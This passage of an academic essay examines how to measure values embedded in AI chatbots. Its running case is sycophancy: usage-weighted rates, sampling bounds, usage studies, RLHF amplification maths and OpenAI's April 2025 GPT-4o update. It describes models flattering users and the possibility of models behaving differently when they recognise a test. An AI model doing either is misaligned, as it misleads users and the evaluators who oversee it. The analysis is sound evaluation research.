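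A is the clearest case of an embedded disvalue, because its users encounter the effect whatever they use it for, without asking for it. B has a weakness that people can exploit, but someone who drafts letters with B for years may never see that weakness. B doesn't embody the disvalue, because the effect isn't a tendency across its central uses.

C is best described as embodying sycophancy as an adviser on personal decisions, the same kind of description that suited the camera with the added torch. A user who asks C whether to leave her husband will hear what she wants to hear nine times out of ten, so C can't be as free of sycophancy as B. Yet it would count as equally free if the effect had to appear in all central uses, because C's lowest rate is zero. It also doesn't seem right to say without qualification that C embodies sycophancy, since more than nine in ten of its conversations are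 free of it.

Even the usage-weighted rate doesn't show how the effect is spread over people, which matters for C. If everyone occasionally asks C about a personal decision, everyone gets some bad advice. If a tenth of users talk to it about nothing else, they get bad advice nearly every time and the others get none.

### How the division of uses changes the verdict

The verdict on C also depends on how finely we divide its uses. If we combine looking up facts and talking over decisions into one category, "asking questions", that category covers 39.9% of conversations. C's rate in it is 8.91/39.9, or about 22%, and the 90% rate no longer appears. If we combine all three central uses as "ordinary conversation", the lowest rate among central uses rises from zero to 8.9%, and C then counts as showing the effect in all of its central uses, though not often.

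A finer division has the opposite result. Suppose C is always sycophantic when users announce a decision (8.91% of conversations) and never when they are still undecided (the other 0.99%). If we treat these as separate uses, C's highest rate is 100%.

The usage-weighted rate stays at 8.91% however we group the conversations, because we are adding up the same sycophantic ones each time. This is a strong reason to prefer it to the other two scores. But it still depends on the unit in which we measure use. If conversations about personal decisions last five times as long as the others, and we weight each conversation by its length, their share of use rises from 9.9% to about 35%, and C's usage-weighted rate rises to about 32%, slightly higher than A's.

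Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. It arises because we can classify an event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. If a user is about to tell C that she has decided to leave her husband, the chance of sycophancy is 8.9% if we class this as a conversation with C, 90% if we class it as a conversation about a personal decision, and 100% if we class it as one in which the user has already made up her mind. People usually treat the problem as an objection to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main rival interpretations have their own versions of it, including the view that probabilities are propensities. If he is right, we can't avoid the problem by saying we care about the program's inner tendency rather than how often anything happens.

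Evaluators can reduce this problem by deciding how to divide uses before they measure anything, so that nobody can merge categories afterwards to improve the result. They can also prefer divisions that someone could act on. For example, a user knows beforehand that she wants to talk about her marriage and can talk to a friend instead, and a company can change how its program responds to such conversations. Neither could act in time on a category that was recognisable only after the bad answer had arrived.

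### Suitable proportions and baselines

None of this determines how high a rate has to be. Philosophers who study dispositions, such as fragility, face the same problem. On the simplest analysis, a thing is fragile if it would break if someone dropped it. Manley and Wasserman (2008) reject this analysis and more refined versions of it in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*. One of their counterexamples is a sturdy concrete block with a single weak spot. If the block lands on one particular corner, at exactly the right angle and force, a chain reaction breaks it, but the block is not fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass may survive one particular kind of fall and still be fragile.

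As Vetter (2011) explains in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, their solution is that a thing is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if and only if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the cases where those circumstances hold. This also explains how one thing can be more fragile than another, since it would break in more of the cases. System B resembles the concrete block, and A resembles the glass.

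Manley and Wasserman's theory differs from Brey's in that it counts possible cases, whether or not they ever happen. A crystal glass remains fragile even if its owner always keeps it in a cabinet. An embedded value, by contrast, depends on what people actually do with the artefact. So B may well be disposed to be sycophantic under pressure without embodying sycophancy. Counting actual use is also more practical, because anyone with good enough records can count conversations, whereas proportions of possible cases, as Vetter notes, are not really simple percentages.

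Vetter's main complaint is that the word "suitable" is too vague to be much use, because it has to cover very different proportions of cases. She supposes that a typical fragile thing breaks in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it. But in an example from Manley and Wasserman, a man counts as disposed to become violent in the evening if he does so on about a third of evenings. And if fragility is a disposition to break in any situation, including standing safely in a cupboard, the proportion may be below 1%.

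For artefacts, the answer depends partly on the value in question, and no single percentage could serve for both reliability and safety. A dictionary with an error in one entry in a thousand is reliable, but a car whose brakes fail on one journey in a thousand is unsafe.

The answer also depends on what we compare the artefact with. Vetter observes that even fragile things hardly ever break when we count every situation, but they still break more often than things that aren't fragile. System A is sycophantic in 30% of conversations, which is worse than a reference book, since a book can't adjust its contents to please the reader. But if A's users would otherwise ask colleagues who tell them what they want to hear 35% of the time, A makes them slightly better informed than they would have been.

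So the usage-weighted test needs a baseline. Let b(u) be the rate at which the effect would occur in use u with the alternative. The artefact's contribution is then Σw(u)[p(u) − b(u)], which is minus five percentage points for A compared with the colleagues. The right alternative depends on the decision being made. A person choosing whether to use A should compare it with what they would do instead. Its developers should compare it with the best version they could reasonably build, so the colleagues' flattery doesn't excuse a 30% rate.

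### Rare catastrophes

Suppose that under deliberate pressure, system B gave out working instructions for a poison that could kill thousands of people. The usage-weighted rate would still be 0.095%, but that would not make B acceptable. The European Commission's text of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. An effect that occurs in one conversation in a thousand can therefore pose a far greater risk than one that occurs in every third, if it is severe enough. B would need strict controls, and perhaps its developers should not release it.

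It still wouldn't follow that B embodies a disvalue. An inspector needs to ask separately whether an artefact has a tendency across its central uses and whether it is too dangerous to release. The two problems also need different remedies. Developers might deal with B by detecting the pressure and blocking the reply, while A would need changes to its behaviour in every kind of conversation.

A rare harm can still be a sign of an embedded disvalue if it occurs in ordinary use. The car with bad brakes will rarely crash, but its driver risks a crash on every journey. Because this risk is present in all the car's central uses, the car embodies a lack of safety. Drafting letters with B carries no such risk. People who do so may be in danger because someone else might misuse B, but that danger comes from the 0.1% of use and would be the same if they wrote their letters by hand.

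Nuclear weapons show why it matters what we count as a use. Launches are too rare to be typical, but governments build the weapons largely to deter other governments, and a weapon deters because it can destroy a city. The use that keeps these weapons in production therefore involves a constant threat of destruction, even if no one ever launches them. This threat better explains why the weapons embody a disvalue than the strength of our reasons to oppose a launch does.

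### When people change what they do

Because the usage-weighted rate depends on w(u), it can change while the artefact stays the same. If people brought more personal decisions to system C, its usage-weighted rate would exceed A's 30% once those conversations passed a third of the total, and would reach 45% at half of the total. B's rate could also change. If someone published a phrase that put B under the same pressure, and a tenth of all conversations included it, the rate would rise a hundredfold to 9.5%.

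This also covers the baby monitors, which the intentional account could not. As more people use them to eavesdrop on their lodgers, the share of use that harms privacy grows. Once that share is large enough, the monitors embody a disvalue they didn't have before.

The artefact may change how people use it. If users enjoy C's agreeable advice, they may ask it about personal decisions more often, so a high p(u) would gradually increase w(u). A measurement made in the first month would then understate the effect, even if the evaluators counted everything correctly.

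What people value can also change, sometimes because of the artefact. Van de Poel discusses the claim that the birth control pill changed sexual morality. If it did, the pill altered the standards by which people judge it, and people might have judged it differently in later years than when it was introduced, even if its effects on the body and on birth rates were the same. He separates explaining such a change from asking whether it was an improvement. A use that people have come to accept may still be harmful, which is another reason to keep acceptance out of the definition of typical use.

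Designers can't predict all of this. Van de Poel mentions two responses to value changes that are hard to foresee: monitoring a technology's consequences more closely, and making designs more flexible so that people can adjust them later. Both also suit changes in use. Software is easier to adjust than a bridge, but an update may also change p(u) suddenly, so a verdict on a program should include a date and a version number.

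## Measuring an AI system's behaviour in ordinary use and in worst-case tests

To work out a usage-weighted rate for a chatbot, evaluators need to know what people use it for and how often the effect occurs in each kind of use. They can estimate both from a random sample of real conversations. If they have no access to real conversations, they can write realistic ones, but then they have to guess what people ask for and how often.

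In adversarial testing, testers try to make a system do something harmful and change their approach whenever it fails. A single success proves that the behaviour is possible, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary users encounter it, because the testers choose requests that they think are likely to succeed. If they make 500 attempts to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot and succeed in 50, the 10% success rate applies only to those testers and their methods, since a more skilled team might succeed half the time.

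Failed attempts to make a system misbehave prove less than successful ones, because they show only that particular people didn't find a way in the time they had. Someone else may find one later.

Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. A benchmark estimates a tendency only if its questions resemble what users ask, in roughly the same proportions. A benchmark of 500 harmful requests can show which of two models refuses more of them, but it can't show how often either model causes harm in ordinary use.

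### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose evaluators draw 3,000 conversations at random and find no case of some harmful behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in a proportion p of all conversations, and the sampled conversations are independent of each other, the chance of finding no case is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998, or about 0.1%

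If evaluators find no cases of a behaviour in a random sample of 3,000 conversations, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 0.1%, or approximately 3 divided by the sample size. If the true rate were higher than this, more than 95% of such samples would contain at least one case. But a rate just under 0.1% is compatible with the result, and it would mean about 1,000 cases in every million conversations. To bring the bound down to one case in a million, the evaluators would need about 3 million conversations without a case.

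A random sample that shows no sycophancy can mislead. System B, the imaginary assistant that is sycophantic only when someone presses it, is sycophantic in 0.095% of conversations, so a random sample of 3,000 would miss the behaviour completely about 6% of the time. A small team of adversarial testers would probably find it in an afternoon.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluators recognise every case. If they recognise only half, the upper bound doubles to about 0.2%. If the 3,000 conversations come from thirty heavy users, they are not independent, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other, and the upper bound should be higher than the calculation gives.

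### What people use chatbots for

The largest counts come from the companies that run chatbots. The United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives figures for June 2025. Practical guidance made up 29% of messages, followed by seeking information at 24%, up from 14%, and writing, also at 24%, down from 36%. Tutoring, a form of practical guidance, made up about a tenth of all messages, and programming only 4.2%.

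By frequency, then, ChatGPT's central uses are giving practical guidance, providing information and helping with writing. The figures may be less representative of how people use it at work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans and warns that it understates use at work and in education, because it excludes OpenAI's business and school products and its coding tool, Codex.

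Other chatbots have different main uses. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that software development made up about 40% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer AI service. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations with several chatbots, 63.3% of requests to the search-oriented Perplexity sought information, compared with 42.8% for Grok, 38.3% for Gemini and 34.2% for ChatGPT. So the same rate of flattery in relationship advice could affect one product's overall rate of flattery a good deal and another's hardly at all.

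Estimates for a single product also vary with the sample. Writing makes up 24% of ChatGPT use in UNU's figures, 10.6% in ShareChat, and 33.2% in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which analyses the Australian part of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Practical guidance makes up only 14.7% of the Australian sample. Some sources count messages and others count conversations, they cover different periods, and the people in public collections may not be typical users, so these differences need not reflect national habits.

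Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) avoided part of this problem by asking users for their complete histories. The study collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, covering December 2022 to February 2026. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves, rather than asking for information or handing over a task, rose from a few per cent to roughly a fifth or more.

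Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited their participants through a website for paid online tasks, so the shares describe digitally literate people who do such work, not whole countries. Participants contributed an average of about 162 conversations each, so a sample of 200,000 conversations is less informative than 200,000 independent ones. But the rise in expressive use also appeared within individual users' histories, so it can't be due only to new kinds of people joining.

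That rise matters for any disvalue that occurs mostly in personal conversations, but the usual categories are too broad to measure it well. As Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out, "practical guidance" covers both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice. Someone studying bad advice about marriages would need a category for conversations about marriages.

### Which values Claude expresses

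Once the evaluators know the uses, they have to decide what counts as an effect on a value. AI researchers often skip this step. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on people's preferences instead.

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's response. They took a random sample of 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the responses depended substantially on interpretation rather than facts. Claude models then labelled the values in each conversation so that no person had to read users' messages.

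The labels included 3,307 distinct values for Claude. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Others depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" appeared disproportionately in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. This fits the idea of attributing values to a versatile program relative to a particular use.

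In 42.7% of the conversations, Claude supported the values that users expressed, and it resisted them in 5.4%. When Claude was supportive, it named the same value as the user about a fifth of the time. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this was appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy.

These figures fit the expressive conception of embedded values better than Brey's causal one, because they measure what Claude's replies express, not how the replies affect users. To show that Claude tends to promote transparency in Brey's sense, researchers would have to find out what users understood after reading the replies.

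The study also shows that ordinary samples can contain adversarial use. Undesirable values such as "dominance" and "amorality" each occurred in less than 0.16% of the conversations, most of them in about 0.01%. They clustered in particular tasks, and some appeared to come from jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The researchers passed these cases on to Anthropic's safety teams. A value that occurs in 0.01% of conversations would appear in about thirty of the 308,210 studied, but about three in four samples of 3,000 would contain no example of it.

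### How often conversations put users at risk

Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring effects on users. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. Their sample contained 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users had malicious aims. Another rated the disempowerment potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

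The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or fabricating information. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain no such cases about 10% of the time.

The risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe risk potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. We can't compare the 8% directly with the 0.076%, because the 8% includes moderate cases and all three kinds of risk. But the differences between subjects show that Claude's overall rate, like system C's, understates the risk in personal conversations.

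Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. They found that a user's view of reality had been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

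This is strong evidence that such conversations occur in ordinary use, but weaker evidence about how much of the risk comes from Claude. A user who asks a chatbot to settle every moral question contributes to the risk, and might otherwise have asked a domineering friend. The study has no baseline for how users would have fared without Claude, so it doesn't show how much worse off Claude made them.

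The same paper reports that, among conversations on which users chose to give feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The kind of person who gives feedback may have changed during that year, so the trend doesn't show that conversations in general became riskier.

### Comparing models with people

*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) provides a human baseline by giving 30 everyday tasks to 100 people in the United States and to six language models. Each model did every task 100 times. The tasks didn't mention values, but each gave the respondent a chance to act on a value. In 21 of the 30 tasks, all six models differed significantly from the people. The models also differed from one another in 27 tasks.

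One task was to buy a fruit basket, either from a farmers' market for $50 or a chain store for $45. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose the farmers' market and 76% of the people did, but none of the other five models chose it more than 5% of the time. Another task was to buy a battery for $12.50 from a shop that sold its customers' data or for $15 from one that didn't. All six models always paid extra for privacy, compared with 70% of the people. When the task was to work out a restaurant bill with a tip, people added 19.1% on average and GPT-3.5 added 9%.

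Someone who cares about privacy may prefer the models' choice of shop, so a difference from people isn't necessarily a fault. Arunasalam and colleagues argue that an assistant should follow the values of the particular user it is helping, so even a model that matched the average person would often choose wrongly. A model that always pays for privacy promotes privacy in that task, but it may spend the money of a user who would rather have saved $2.50.

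The study used tasks that seemed likely to bring out values, so the results don't estimate how often models depart from people's values in everyday use. The main data were collected in August and September 2024, so the specific choices are now mainly of historical interest, but the method would work just as well on newer models.

### Whether a conversation changes what people value

None of these studies shows that talking to a chatbot changes people. To show that, researchers need to randomly assign people to talk to one or not. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) did this in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a preregistered study of 200 adults in the United States.

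Each participant read three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, they wrote advice and answered a questionnaire about their values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed text that AI models had written about the same dilemma. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help participants think without recommending anything or promoting any value.

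The conversations nevertheless moved people's priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones. On a six-point scale, the shift relative to the fixed text was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These small to medium effects came mostly from people giving more weight to values such as achievement and power. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the differences from the control group were close to zero.

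Rahman and colleagues found an effect on users that nobody had asked for. Accounts based on what users can do when they try tend to leave out such effects. But it is too early to say that chatbots embody selfishness. The shift was temporary, and people's absolute ratings of concern for others hardly fell. All three dilemmas set personal interests against social ones, so we don't know whether the same thing happens in conversations without that conflict, such as a request for a recipe. Conversation also took about four minutes longer than reading, and the extra time spent thinking may have caused some of the shift.

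Even a temporary shift could matter to someone who decides about the job during those few minutes. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not significantly predict how much their priorities shifted, so asking users whether they found a conversation helpful is unlikely to reveal the effect.

### Answers that depend on the wording

A model may answer differently when someone rephrases a question, even if a person would regard the two versions as the same. To check for this, Arunasalam and colleagues repeated some tasks with new wordings or with the options in a different order. New wordings usually made little difference, although they sometimes changed the results for GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models. Reordering the options had a much larger effect. All six models made substantially different choices, though no order brought them close to the human results.

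This weakens the findings about multiple-choice tasks, which include the fruit basket and the battery. A model that chose the same shop 100 times may have been responding partly to the shop's position in the list. Repeating one prompt 100 times measures how much the answers vary for that prompt, but not how much they vary across the ways people might ask. A better test would use 100 different wordings, preferably from real users, with the options in random order.

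Adversarial testers succeed if they find even one unusual phrasing in a thousand that produces a harmful answer. Someone estimating how the system tends to behave should weight that phrasing by how often people use it.

### Classifiers that make mistakes

Nobody can read a million conversations, so large studies rely on automated classifiers, which are usually language models themselves. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one level of a human rating. However, the scale had only four levels, and the classifier could rate a conversation as severe when people rated it as moderate and still be within one level. The first filter also discarded slightly more than 10% of the conversations it should have kept.

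A classifier's small errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. In 100,000 conversations, a rate of 0.076% means 76 severe cases. If the classifier wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 50 of the 76 would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues don't report this error rate, and it may be much lower. But when a behaviour is rare, someone should check a sample of the flagged conversations, as far as privacy allows, because general agreement with human raters isn't enough.

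How people check the labels also matters. In *Values in the Wild*, human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the values Claude identified. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) used the same instructions with a different model and different data. People then saw each answer with four possible values, one of which was the model's label, and could choose any or none. At least one of three people chose the model's label about 77% of the time. For empathy, the figure was only 38%, perhaps because people expect a chatbot to be empathetic and notice empathy only when it is stronger than usual.

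The two percentages come from different models and data, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the checking method. But the second test is more demanding, because it is easier to agree with a label than to arrive at it independently. In 46% of the examples, Arora and colleagues' annotators disagreed with each other about whether any of the values was present, so there was no agreed answer to check a classifier against.

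### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect classifier would give the wrong rate for ordinary use if a model behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Regulators measured the emissions correctly, but the results didn't apply to ordinary driving. A language model could behave differently during tests without anyone designing it to, because test questions often look artificial, and a model that has learnt from a lot of text about tests may answer them differently from real requests.

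Suppose a chatbot gives flattering answers in 20% of ordinary conversations but in only 5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the test conversations, the test will show a rate of 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%, or 11%, which is little more than half the rate in ordinary use. Adding more test questions of the same kind won't correct this, because the error comes from the chatbot behaving differently when it recognises a test.

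Sampling real conversations after release largely avoids the problem, since those conversations aren't tests. But developers also need to know how a model behaves before release. They can make tests harder to recognise by using real requests that people made to an earlier version, with those users' permission, and then compare the results with behaviour after release. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the tests, although a change in what people ask could also cause it.

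In adversarial testing, a model's ability to recognise tests mainly makes refusals harder to interpret, since the model may have refused only because the request looked like a test. If it gives dangerous instructions, it is capable of giving them, whether or not it recognised the test.

### Changing one value can change others

When a test reveals a problem, developers may retrain the model to express a better value. Arora and colleagues examined what else such retraining changes. They trained eight freely available models to prefer answers that expressed one of fifteen values, ranging from honesty and empathy to deception and violence. In the main tests, they also instructed each model to express the value it had been trained to express.

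The method worked for most of the values, though much less well for deception and violence. One model, OLMo-2-Instruct, expressed the target value in 2.7% of its answers before any change and in 56.4% after training and instruction. Instruction alone raised the rate to 53.8%, so training added little. Training added much more in models that had not yet learnt to follow instructions.

Models also expressed values related to the ones they had learnt, such as innovation after learning creativity and fairness after learning justice. Their scores in general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. But on average across the models, learning any of the fifteen values made them express more empathy and validate the user more, even for values such as privacy and legality that have no obvious connection with either. A developer who wanted only a more open-minded model might therefore get one that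 is also more likely to tell users they are right.

Models that had learnt honesty, empathy or legality also refused more harmful requests, while models that had learnt deception or violence refused fewer. Surprisingly, learning creativity reduced refusals more than learning deception or violence did. Someone who tested the models only for creativity would have missed this.

The models were small by current standards, with 8 to 13 billion adjustable parameters, and the researchers used only one form of preference training, in English. Larger models may respond differently. Automated judges, which can make mistakes, scored the validation and the refusals. Still, the side effects appeared in models from three developers, which is enough reason for a company that changes one value to repeat its other tests, since the earlier results came from the model before the change.

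## How sycophancy arises in language models and how common it is

Arora and colleagues found that training a model for one value can also make it more likely to validate its users. Developers can therefore increase sycophancy without meaning to. How often users encounter sycophancy depends partly on which behaviours we count, because researchers use the word for several.

### Three kinds of sycophancy, and courtesy

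A model may abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it. For example, it may say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then apologise and agree when the user insists on Sydney. It may also endorse a user's conduct, such as by telling someone who read a partner's private messages that anyone would have done the same. Or it may praise weak work, such as a business plan with no mention of customers.

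Testers can check whether a model has abandoned a correct answer to a factual question, such as the capital of a country, by looking the answer up. They can't look up whether someone behaved well, so researchers usually compare the model's verdicts on conduct with people's. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for excessive affirmation of users themselves, including their actions and self-image. A model can be sycophantic in this sense even when it contradicts the user, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them.

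Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, classify sycophancy differently, by whether a model goes along with a user's facts, evaluations or feelings. They also distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model states something with no basis in reality or in its data. A sycophantic answer may be entirely true, like a book review that mentions only the good chapters. Human flatterers usually want something in return, but Du and colleagues think models have no such motive and that their sycophancy comes from training and design.

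Courtesy concerns how a model says something. "The opening is lovely, but the argument doesn't work" is polite and still tells the writer what is wrong. A rough test is whether the verdict would change if the user had hoped for a different one. If only the wording would change, the model is being courteous. The test misses a model that praises every poem regardless of what its author hopes for, so we also need an independent idea of how good the poem is.

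A cool tone can also hide sycophancy. Stanford (2026) quotes an example from the study by Cheng and colleagues in which a user had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Not all agreement is sycophantic, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, where a model validates something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Their automated grader first assesses whether the user's claim is valid and then how the model responded to it. It matched the majority of human labels on 275 of 299 examples. Counting every endorsement will produce a higher rate for the same model than using this definition.

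### How preference training can amplify agreement

A language model that has only learnt from text doesn't yet make a good assistant. Developers improve it by preference training, which typically has three stages:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, chooses the better one.
2. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score, so that the answers judges prefer tend to score higher.
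3. They adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores, while penalising it for moving too far from where it started.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that if one answer's reward exceeds another's by d, judges prefer the higher-reward answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Judges would therefore split evenly between answers with equal rewards, and would choose an answer with an advantage of 0.5 about 62% of the time.

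If the last stage worked perfectly, the resulting model would follow this formula:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and y is a possible answer. The starting model gives that answer with probability π_ref(y|x), and the trained model gives it with probability π*(y|x). The reward model scores it r(x,y). β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point, so a smaller β lets the reward change the probabilities more. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, we divide the right-hand side by its total over all possible answers.

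Suppose a user shows the model a weak poem, and it can either praise the poem or politely explain what is wrong with it. The starting model praises it 20% of the time. The reward model scores praise 0.5 higher than criticism, and β is 0.25. Training then multiplies the odds of praise by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.39:

(0.2 × 7.39) / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8) ≈ 0.65

The trained model praises the poem about 65% of the time, although judges preferred the praise in only 62% of comparisons. Their slight preference more than tripled the rate, without anyone asking for a flattering model. The rate would rise only to 29% with β at 1, but to 97% with β at 0.1.

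The result also depends on the starting model. If it praised the poem only 1% of the time, the same reward and a β of 0.25 would raise the rate to about 7%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a model is largely protected from this effect if it assigns a high probability to the right answer whatever the user believes. This gives some reason to expect less sycophancy about well-known facts than about poems, which the starting model might either praise or criticise.

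Real models can give a huge number of answers to a prompt. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for a given prompt, ideal training increases sycophancy exactly when exp(r/β) is higher on average for the starting model's sycophantic answers than for its other answers. (Their β is the reciprocal of the β used here.) When training stays close to the starting model, this condition reduces to sycophantic answers having a higher average reward than other answers. When training moves further away, a few sycophantic answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase sycophancy, even if sycophantic answers have a lower average reward.

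For example, suppose every honest answer gets a reward of 1, while a tenth of the sycophantic answers get 3 and the rest get 0. The sycophantic answers average 0.3. Training with β at 2 reduces sycophancy from 20% to 17%, but training with β at 0.5 increases it to 58%. So developers can't rule out the problem by checking that honest answers score better on average.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write several answers and showing the user the highest-scoring one. If praise always scored higher, a user who got the best of five answers would see criticism only when all five were critical, which would raise the 20% rate to 67%.

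### Whether the judges really prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provided early evidence of people preferring answers that agree with the user, using a dataset that Anthropic uses to make models more helpful. Other things being equal, answers that matched the user's views were somewhat more likely to be chosen, and this match was consistently one of the best predictors of people's choices. But the scoring model also gave higher scores to truthful answers, so the pressure to agree competed with pressure to be truthful.

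Bhattacharjee and colleagues later examined three datasets, including Anthropic's, and graded how far each answer agreed with the user. They compared the answers people preferred with those they passed over:

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
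| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public who compare models on an open website, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study diverse values. Who the judges are and what developers ask them to do may therefore matter more than any general human liking for flattery.

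Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter. That is fair, but weak preferences can still have strong effects. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF, which corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.35. With β at 0.25, that advantage would raise a 20% rate of agreement to 51%. A real reward model would learn different advantages for different prompts, so this calculation only illustrates how much training can amplify a small gap.

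Automated judges may also make models more sycophantic, because their instructions often mention qualities such as empathy or supportiveness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected twenty values that seemed likely to make such a judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using judge instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised the values. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that well-meant instructions can increase sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

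Some sycophancy arises only after training, when the model is given information about the user. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A conversation that revealed someone else's personality also increased it, but a long analytical text slightly reduced it, so the length of the added text does not explain the increase. A test without a profile would probably understate how much sycophancy users encounter in a product that remembers them.

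### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave two public accounts of an update that made one of its models markedly more sycophantic. It began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

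The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

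According to the second account, the model complimented users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said this raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. None of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy specifically. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users rather than flattery in everyday conversations.

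The trial with real users was closer to ordinary use in one respect, because people brought their own questions. But it recorded measures such as ratings and usage, which flattery can improve, so even a representative sample would not help much in detecting sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. More people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before, which made the same fault more serious, and OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to notice the change.

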